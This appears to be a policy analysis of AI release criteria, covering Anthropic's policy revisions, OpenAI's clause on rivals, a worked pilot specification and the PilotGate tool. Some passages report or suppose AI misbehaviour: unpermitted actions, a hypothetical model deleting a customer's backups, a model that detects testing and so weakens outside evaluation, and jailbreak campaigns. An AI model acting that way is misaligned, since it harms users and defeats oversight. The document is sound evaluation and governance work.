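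Two changes in 2025 are harder to assess. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, an Anthropic researcher had earlier cited that commitment as evidence that the policy had real conditions for pausing. Less than two months after dropping it, Anthropic activated its third level, ASL-3, for the first time.

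On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3. The standard had required protection against model theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic's reason was that the standard chiefly concerned large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model that could help with biological weapons, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model would not change that risk much. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic must have known a good deal about both the model and its own security by the middle of May. It did not state in the changelog whether it would have met the earlier wording.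 If it would have, saying so could have removed most of the suspicion.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Besides removing the implied promise to pause, version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with the higher safety levels, which Anthropic had never fully defined. It also moved protection against theft by the most capable states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

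Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, the officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check of its procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months that cover some internal models as well as public ones. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

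Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Trials had not cleared up the "grey zone" that Karnofsky described, partly because stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. And one company alone probably could not provide some of the protections that later levels would need.

The main argument, about collective action, was that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A second argument was that the old policy created a perverse incentive to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, a pressure Karnofsky had felt.

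The collective action argument explains why an unconditional promise is risky, but Anthropic's old promise always had an exception. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course for imminent catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the situation in which one company pauses while less careful ones race ahead "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic replaced the rule before it had reason to use the exception.

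The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic rewrote the policy in response to one model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. However, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, so it was not a sudden response. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the detailed case would have covered.

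Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was the best option. They also valued the new reports, but they worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

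Anthropic's new policy also changed the default. Under the old policy, the company started with strong protections and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what rivals do, but when their actions are unknown, the old one keeps the stronger protections in place.

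Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to abandon its promises openly than to break them quietly later. He still held that they were promises, that people had relied on them, and that people should trust the company less as a result. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who called the old policy unworkable but said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Thomas conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound more binding than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement.

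The two assessments are compatible because they address different questions. Williams and Freund mostly ask whether the new policy is better than the old one would have been in practice, while Mowshowitz asks how breaking the old policy affects the value of the next promise. Judged by the five questions, Anthropic rewrote the policy openly and explained the change well. The main failing was that the company had let people believe for more than two years that such a change was very unlikely.

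Mowshowitz also made a testable prediction, saying he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. He did not specify how long or how costly the pause would have to be, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's November pause in general releases, which its policy did not require, meets this condition.

### A threshold that Anthropic kept rewording

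Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In May it broadened the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in one respect and narrowed it in another. The threshold used to cover only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and it now includes weapons that are comparably destructive. But it now applies only if a model can replace scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried that this ignored other routes to the same weapons.

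The threshold for automated AI research has caused the most trouble. A company crosses it if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling progress itself rather than researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

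In July, Anthropic decided that AI merely making up for a slowdown would not meet its threshold, which is meant to detect a runaway acceleration. For example, progress without AI's help might fall to 0.6 of its best earlier pace, and AI might raise it to 1.2. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress would be only 20% faster than before. The decision clarified which pace to compare against and left the pass mark at two.

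This revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that the company's next Risk Report would cover. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant METR researchers leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76 times, compared with 81 times for a factor of two. When a result is that close, even a clarification can change whether the models count as crossing the threshold, so publishing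 the assessment under both wordings would have helped.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This counts in its favour, because a company that was rewording the threshold to avoid ever reaching it would hardly have done this. The declaration also fits the prediction that people declare bad news more readily when it triggers fewer penalties. But because crossing the threshold no longer forces a pause, the declaration is weak evidence that Anthropic would have made it under the old rules. Outsiders also can't check the decision properly, because some of the forecasts behind it are confidential.

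Anthropic handles its roadmap goals better. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of each former goal, with the date it was set, the target date and the outcome. In February the company set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It reported reaching that goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can at least compare the result with the original goal.

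### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

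An exit condition written beforehand is a form of pre-specification. The plan for a medical trial can set out when investigators may stop early, and those who follow it are not usually seen as changing the criteria. OpenAI's clause has the same merit because it states in advance that the requirements depend on rivals. Anthropic put its own such condition in a footnote, which many readers missed.

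But a condition limits a company only if outsiders can tell whether it has been met and what the company may then do. OpenAI's clause is vague on both. Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 95% of attacks, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The limit on overall risk ought to prevent so large a drop, but the clause doesn't put a number on "meaningfully". If five companies in turn each raised the risk by 4%, and each considered its increase negligible, the risk would rise by 22% in total.

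A stricter clause might require an outside tester to confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected. It could also set a minimum standard, such as stopping 90% of attacks, and make any adjustment lapse after 90 days unless the board renews it. OpenAI would lose some flexibility but could still respond to a reckless competitor.

Anthropic will now delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors have strong protections, it will match them. Mowshowitz pointed out that neither condition covers a close race against a rival with weaker protections, which he considered the most likely situation. Amodei added a broader condition in November, writing that Anthropic would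 stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check that condition because it depends on what the company believes.

### Scoring the changes

| Change | Before the results? | Dated and public? | Reason given? | Who approved it? | Results against the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's benefit rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, unrelated to the experiment | Parliament | Yes, for 2017 |
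| Debit card extensions | No, after interim findings | Yes | Yes | Government and parliament | No pass mark existed |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No, after missing some rules | Yes | Yes | Its board | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Its board | Not in the changelog |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes, at length | Its board | Partly, through Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Its board | Not in the changelog |
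| OpenAI's clause, if used | Trigger set beforehand | Promised | Partly promised | Not specified | Not promised |

Every change that has taken effect was public and came with a reason, so checking for publication and a stated reason does little to separate good amendments from bad ones. Checking when the change was made and whether results were reported against the old rule works much better. Checking approval is somewhere in between. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust cannot veto them.

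Mowshowitz argued that companies should sometimes loosen their rules, but that they should need a much stronger justification when the rules are about to constrain a particular model. A simple way to make loosening harder in that situation is to apply the looser rule only from the next model onwards. Anthropic could then have narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and still judged Claude Opus 4 by the old one. If the old standard was pointless, the company could have released the model anyway and recorded an exception.

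The developer with the temporary files can do the same. If its board already knew the counts when it proposed the change, 0.55 remains the official result and the model has failed. The safety officer can then decide whether 0.38 is a good enough reason to sign an override.

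## A worked set of criteria for one release

The developer with 200 organisations can now write a full specification. The numbers below are illustrative, and a developer with other customers and risks should choose different ones.

The developer recruits a mix of organisations that matches the mix it expects among its later customers. For eight weeks, its software randomly assigns each task to the new model or an unchanged copy of the current public one. The developer aims for 200,000 tasks on each model, or about 18 per model per day at each organisation. Meanwhile, outside testers attack the version meant for general release, with all its safeguards on. They work in campaigns, each limited to one tester, ten hours and 20 accounts.

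| Outcome | Comparison | Pass mark | Evidence standard | Date | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful misuse: share of campaigns that obtain seriously harmful help | A fixed level | Below 5% | 95% confidence, which allows 3 successes in 153 campaigns | End of week seven | Head of the outside testing team |
| Unpermitted actions per 100,000 tasks | Current model, same organisations | Half the current rate | Whole 97% confidence interval for the ratio below one half | End of week eight | Head of measurement, who does not report to the product team |
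| Legitimate work wrongly blocked: share of tasks | Current model | No more than 1 percentage point higher | Whole 97% interval below 1 point, from 5,000 tasks read on each model | End of week eight | Head of customer support |
| Benefit to users: share of results a blind marker accepts without correction | Current model | Higher | Whole 97% interval above zero, from 2,000 results on each model | End of week eight | An outside marker |

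The intervals are 97% because the developer may want a second look at the data after an extension.

### Why these marks

The mark for misuse is a fixed level, not a comparison with an older or rival model, because another model's weak safeguards would not make a successful attack any less harmful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests judging testers' success against the resources they use, so each campaign has a limit on hours and accounts. The number of campaigns comes from a table by Srivastava. To show with 95% confidence that safeguards stop at least 95% of campaigns, a developer needs 59 campaigns with no safeguard failures, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. The longest test is the least likely to fail a good system. If attackers succeed in 1% of campaigns, the developer has a 55% chance of passing the 59-campaign test and a 93% chance of passing the 153-campaign test.

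The mark for unpermitted actions is based on the assumption that customers will give the new model twice as many tasks. Of all the outcomes, unpermitted actions need the most exact definition. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a usable definition of serious misbehaviour as something a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 0.47 times as many flags at that level or above as its predecessor, but 0.70 times as many milder flags. A developer that decided afterwards which flags to count could therefore choose its own result.

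The measured improvement also depends on the models' settings. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of office work, 3.4% of Astra's runs and 18.8% of its predecessor's had a misaligned outcome, a ratio of 0.18. With the default instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, a ratio of 0.38. For unauthorised transactions alone, the ratio with those instructions was 0.58. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise objects that the improvement was much smaller in realistic settings than in OpenAI's staged hacking test. The developer should count only serious actions, count all kinds together, and test both models with the settings customers will get.

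Stronger safeguards are worth having even if they wrongly block some work. Before launching Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. With a margin of 1 percentage point, a customer who runs 100 tasks a week would have at most about one more wrongly blocked each week.

The benefit criterion requires the model to do better work because the public otherwise has little reason to accept new risks from it. Blind marking avoids relying on users' estimates of the time they save.

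Requiring all four results will sometimes hold back a good model. Suppose attackers succeed in 1% of campaigns, the new model takes 150 unpermitted actions per 100,000 tasks and the old model takes 400, both models wrongly block 2% of tasks, and markers accept 84% of the new model's results and 80% of the old model's. The chances of meeting the four standards are then about 93%, 80%, 92% and 87%. The 80% chance of meeting the standard for unpermitted actions allows for similarity among tasks at the same organisation, which means 1,000 of them give about as much information as 500 independent ones. If the four results are independent of each other, the chance of meeting all four standards in week eight is about 60%. A developer that finds this too low should recruit more organisations before it starts.

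### The decision rule

The one-sentence criterion treated everything short of a pass alike. With three possible results, the developer can respond differently to bad evidence and to weak evidence:

- *Pass.* All four outcomes meet their standards and no severe incident has occurred. General release goes ahead within a week.
- *Fail.* A severe incident occurs, more than three attack campaigns succeed, or the whole interval for another outcome lies on the wrong side of its mark. Access stays with the 200 organisations while the developer repairs the model and runs a second stage with fresh data. If that fails too, this model does not go on general release.
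- *Inconclusive.* Anything else. The stage continues for another eight weeks, with up to 400 vetted organisations. If the result is still not a pass, it counts as a fail.

A severe incident is one in which the model caused or made possible a permanent loss of important data, a break-in to somebody else's systems or a physical injury. An outside investigator decides whether an event qualifies. The chief executive can override a fail or an inconclusive result only if the safety officer co-signs and the developer publishes the reasons.

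Anyone can propose an amendment, but the safety officer and one outside adviser must approve it, and neither may have seen results broken down by model. The developer publishes the amendment within two days, with answers to the five questions on amendments, and still reports the result under the old wording. The developer can tighten a criterion at any time. Once anyone has compared the two models, a looser criterion applies only from the next model.

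The OpenAI system card has a dated change log, which is a good start. In the 22 September entry, OpenAI reports correcting Astra's scores on a health test after finding a misconfiguration. On 9 September it removed a plot comparing models, to reduce confusion. A record of success criteria should keep the old scores and plot available.

### What to publish

Before the first organisation gets access, the developer publishes the table, the decision rule, the definitions and the amendment procedure. Within two weeks of the decision, it publishes all four results with their intervals, every severe incident and any override. It can keep attack prompts, how its detectors work, and customers' names and logs confidential. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential test plan.

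OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise its safety results where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. It makes sense to redact or summarise the details of a working attack, but not the pass mark. A developer worried about headlines over three successful attacks can reduce that problem by explaining beforehand that the criterion allows for them.

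### Conditions for reversing a general release

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) is a good source for the timing of this part: *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that developers have rollback procedures in place before they deploy an agent, though nobody has yet validated its framework empirically. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, goes further by making the reversal automatic. An agent gains autonomy for a class of tasks by meeting an evidence standard, and loses it when a measure passes its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. The developer could commit itself to four conditions:

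1. If a monitor raises an alarm about a severe incident and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they switch off the affected capability.
2. If a universal jailbreak becomes public and the developer has not blocked it within 72 hours, the riskiest capabilities go back to vetted customers only.
3. If the rate of unpermitted actions no longer meets its original standard at the end of the third month, customers go back to the old model.
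4. If an outside test shows that a successful attack could do four times as much harm as the developer assumed, it repeats the attack test within a month, with a pass mark of 1.25% instead of 5%. The riskiest capabilities go back to vetted customers if the safeguards fail.

The first condition adapts a rule that OpenAI described in August for its own research. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, its teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing a public product inconveniences many more people, so the developer should be able to switch off one capability at a time. The fourth condition is demanding because showing a success rate below 1.25% takes 239 campaigns with no successes.

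Access can also return in steps. The Associated Press reported that the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 offline, then two weeks later let the model return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

### First result: a clean pass

At the end of week eight, the developer has these results:

| Outcome | Current model | New model | Evidence | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
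| Successful attack campaigns | Not tested | 2 of 153 | True rate below 4.1% | Below 5% |
| Unpermitted actions per 100,000 tasks | 400 | 150 | Ratio 0.30 to 0.46 | Below 0.5 |
| Legitimate work wrongly blocked | 1.8% | 2.1% | Change of −0.3 to 0.9 points | Below 1 point |
| Results accepted by the marker | 80.0% | 84.5% | Gain of 1.9 to 7.1 points | Above 0 |

The second row is based on counts of 800 and 300. If every task were independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio would be $\sqrt{1/300+1/800}\approx0.068$. Because the effective number of independent tasks is only half the actual number, the standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$ to 0.096, and the 97% interval runs from $0.375\,e^{-2.17\times0.096}$ to $0.375\,e^{2.17\times0.096}$.

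General release goes ahead, but the developer will first want to block the techniques used in the two successful attacks, which will change the system that the testers attacked. If the developer only updates a classifier, the testers could repeat those two campaigns and check that the update doesn't block more legitimate work. If it retrains the model, they should start testing again. In between, the safety officer has to judge whether the change is small enough for the old results to count.

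### Second result: good averages and one severe incident

Suppose all those results are the same, but in week six a logistics company asks the new model to clear out old files and it deletes the backups too. The company permanently loses four days of orders.

The average rate of unpermitted actions is still excellent. Comparison with the current model doesn't help with an event this rare, because one incident against none, in 200,000 tasks each, could easily be chance. The absolute rate is more informative. One incident in 200,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 8 million and 1 in 36,000. If the public gives the model 10 million tasks a day, that would mean between one and 280 such incidents daily, with a best estimate of 50.

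The result is therefore a fail. If the developer repairs the failure by training the model to be more careful, and the model then passes 59 re-creations of the incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure now happens in less than 5% of such situations. At the top of the range, that could still leave 14 incidents a day. It would be safer to change the software so that the model cannot delete backups.

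Two matters remain open to judgement. The product team may argue that the company caused the loss by giving the model access to its backups, and the investigator will have to decide how much care the developer should expect of customers. The safety officer may think another full eight weeks is excessive after a narrow change to permissions. It would be reasonable to co-sign an override for a shorter second stage, but the developer would have to publish the reason.

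### Third result: too little data and a rival's launch

The organisations start slowly, and by the end of week eight each model has done only 40,000 tasks. The current model has taken 160 unpermitted actions and the new one 60. The ratio is again 0.375, but its 97% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.54. The new model has met the criteria for the other three outcomes. On the same day, a rival releases a similar model to everyone.

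This result is inconclusive, so the stage continues. At the current pace, each model will have done 80,000 tasks by week 16. If the true ratio is 0.375, the developer will have only about a 54% chance of passing at that point. Doubling the number of organisations would raise that chance to about 75%, so the developer should start recruiting more immediately.

The rival's launch changes the stakes of the release, but it does not make the new model less likely to delete a customer's files. Attackers may now get similar help elsewhere, so widening access adds less harm, and the developer loses more sales by waiting. Suppose the launch cuts the loss from a faulty release from $990 million to $495 million and raises the loss from holding back from $10 million to $20 million. Under the stakes formula, the developer would still need to be 96% sure that the model is safe enough, down from 99%.

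The safety board could decide that this justifies an override, but it would have to estimate how much harm the rival's model displaces, which nobody will know on launch day. The pressure to override will be strong because eight weeks is already long by current standards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and to paying customers "in the coming days".

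### PilotGate's rules

PilotGate is the most detailed published attempt to turn pilot evidence into decisions of this kind. The software implements the framework Srivastava published in November 2026. It is for companies choosing AI projects, such as a tool that handles refunds, rather than for laboratories releasing frontier models.

Under the framework, a company evaluates a use of AI at a particular scope, which includes how much the system may do alone, how closely people check it, how many cases it handles and whom it affects. The company first decides what the system may do in a pilot, then whether the pilot is worth paying for, and finally whether to expand. To expand, the use must pass separate gates for risk and value, and a large expected profit cannot make up for failing on risk. If it passes both, the company scales up. The company redesigns a use that fails on risk, redesigns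 or stops one that fails on value, and extends the pilot if evidence is missing.

The scope of a release matters because the same loss limit can require much stronger checks at a higher volume. For example, a refund system handles 300 cases a day in a pilot, 1% of them are unsafe, and each unsafe case that gets through costs $200. Even without checks, the expected loss is $219,000 a year, below the company's limit of $300,000. At 1,644 cases a day, the expected loss without checks is $1.2 million a year, so the company has to stop 75% of the unsafe cases to stay within its limit. Its reviewers can read only 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they read, so they stop about 31% of all unsafe cases, which is too few to justify the expansion even if the pilot went well.

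PilotGate limits how evidence can be reused. Evidence from a closely supervised system never carries over to one that acts more freely. Evidence from a smaller volume can carry over to a larger one only with a justified assumption, and only up to six times the original volume. A safeguard test expires after 180 days.

Srivastava labels the sixfold limit, the 180 days, the risk table and the levels of acceptable risk as prototype policy. All the worked cases are synthetic. The software passes 279 tests, which show that it follows its rules but not that the rules suit a real organisation. An independent review found that an earlier version had approved an expansion even though the safeguards had caught 0 of 59 planted attempts. Any developer that automates its decision rule should first test it on obviously bad results.

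### PilotGate and the 200 organisations

Under PilotGate's default settings, no level of remaining risk is acceptable for expanding a system that acts autonomously without limits. The developer would have to cap what its model may do, for example by requiring approval for deletions and payments. These are the likely decisions for the three invented results:

| Result | The specification | PilotGate, no cap on autonomy | PilotGate, with a cap |
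|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | General release | Redesign | Extend the pilot |
| One severe incident | Repair and a second stage | Redesign | Redesign |
| Too little data | Extend once | Redesign | Extend the pilot |

The clean pass with a cap leads only to an extension because general release is too large a jump. Going from 200 organisations to 20,000 would multiply the volume by 100. If each step can increase volume at most sixfold, the developer would have to expand to 1,200 organisations, then 7,200, then 20,000, and collect new evidence at each step. The two extra eight-week stages would add nearly four months. Even then, evidence from vetted organisations might not apply to the public.

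PilotGate's caution about scale is an advantage over the specification, which relies on conditions for reversal to catch later problems. A compromise would be to release in tenfold steps after a clean pass, spending two weeks at each step. But no evidence supports the sixfold limit, and a general-purpose model does not have one volume, one type of customer or one kind of loss. The framework would work better for a single capability, such as letting the model make payments.

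### Simpler gates

Other published schemes are easier to apply but leave more to chance or discretion. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes approving an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests, rejecting one that passes fewer than 80%, and referring those in between to a senior person. An agent that passes 19 of 20 tests would qualify, although its true pass rate could be as low as 75%. The rule also counts all failed tests equally, so an agent could qualify despite a disastrous failure.

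*AgentAssay* (2026) accounts for statistical error by setting error limits in advance and allowing an inconclusive result. However, an inconclusive result goes to manual review instead of blocking deployment, because teams may be willing to accept the uncertainty. This is practical for a minor software update that a team can undo in minutes, but reviewers would be under great pressure to approve a frontier model on the day of a rival's launch.

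*CAGE-1* (2026) describes five levels of readiness, from an agent that works only in a sandbox to one that carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring. The levels would help the developer widen permissions gradually, but the developer would still need a pass mark for moving from one level to the next.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its thresholds. Srivastava tested a public sample from Amazon Web Services for prioritising AI projects. The code gave a project a "no go" only if three warning signs occurred together, but according to the documentation any one was enough. The same project got a conditional "go" from the code and a "no go" under the documented rule. Running invented results through a specification before the stage begins is an easy way to find such mistakes.

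### What needs a regulator

A laboratory could adopt nearly all of this specification for its next model without anyone else's permission. It can write and publish the criteria, keep a copy of the old model, hire outside testers and markers, and give its safety officer the power to refuse an override. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that persist because experts disagree from those where people know what to do but have not done it, and most of these steps address the second kind.

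A laboratory can't settle common definitions alone. If one company counts any harmful answer as a successful attack and another counts only a working exploit, their attack success rates are barely comparable. Researchers and standards bodies are better placed to agree on such definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting AI agents, which is a broad principle to start from.

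Legal power is necessary where a company could gain by refusing, and a public register of criteria is the clearest case. Any company can post its criteria on its own website, but a voluntary register would tend to attract the careful companies and would not show how many limited stages had no criteria. A regulator could require an entry before each limited stage of a frontier model, keep every version, and publish the result when the stage ends, while keeping attack details confidential. It would not have to set the pass marks, which vary between models and would take a long time to agree on.

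Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether a release warrants outside testing. According to the OpenAI system card, Apollo Research had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra. Because time was short and the model often detected that it was being tested, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. A law could guarantee qualified testers several weeks with the version meant for release and protect their right to publish unfavourable findings. Testing every minor update for that long would be wasteful, so the guarantee should apply only to new frontier models and major increases in what models are allowed to do.

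A regulator could also help with the third invented result. The developer that waits for more data loses customers to the rival that doesn't, and no internal rule can change that. If both companies had to register criteria and report their results, the rival would at least have to show what evidence it had for releasing first.
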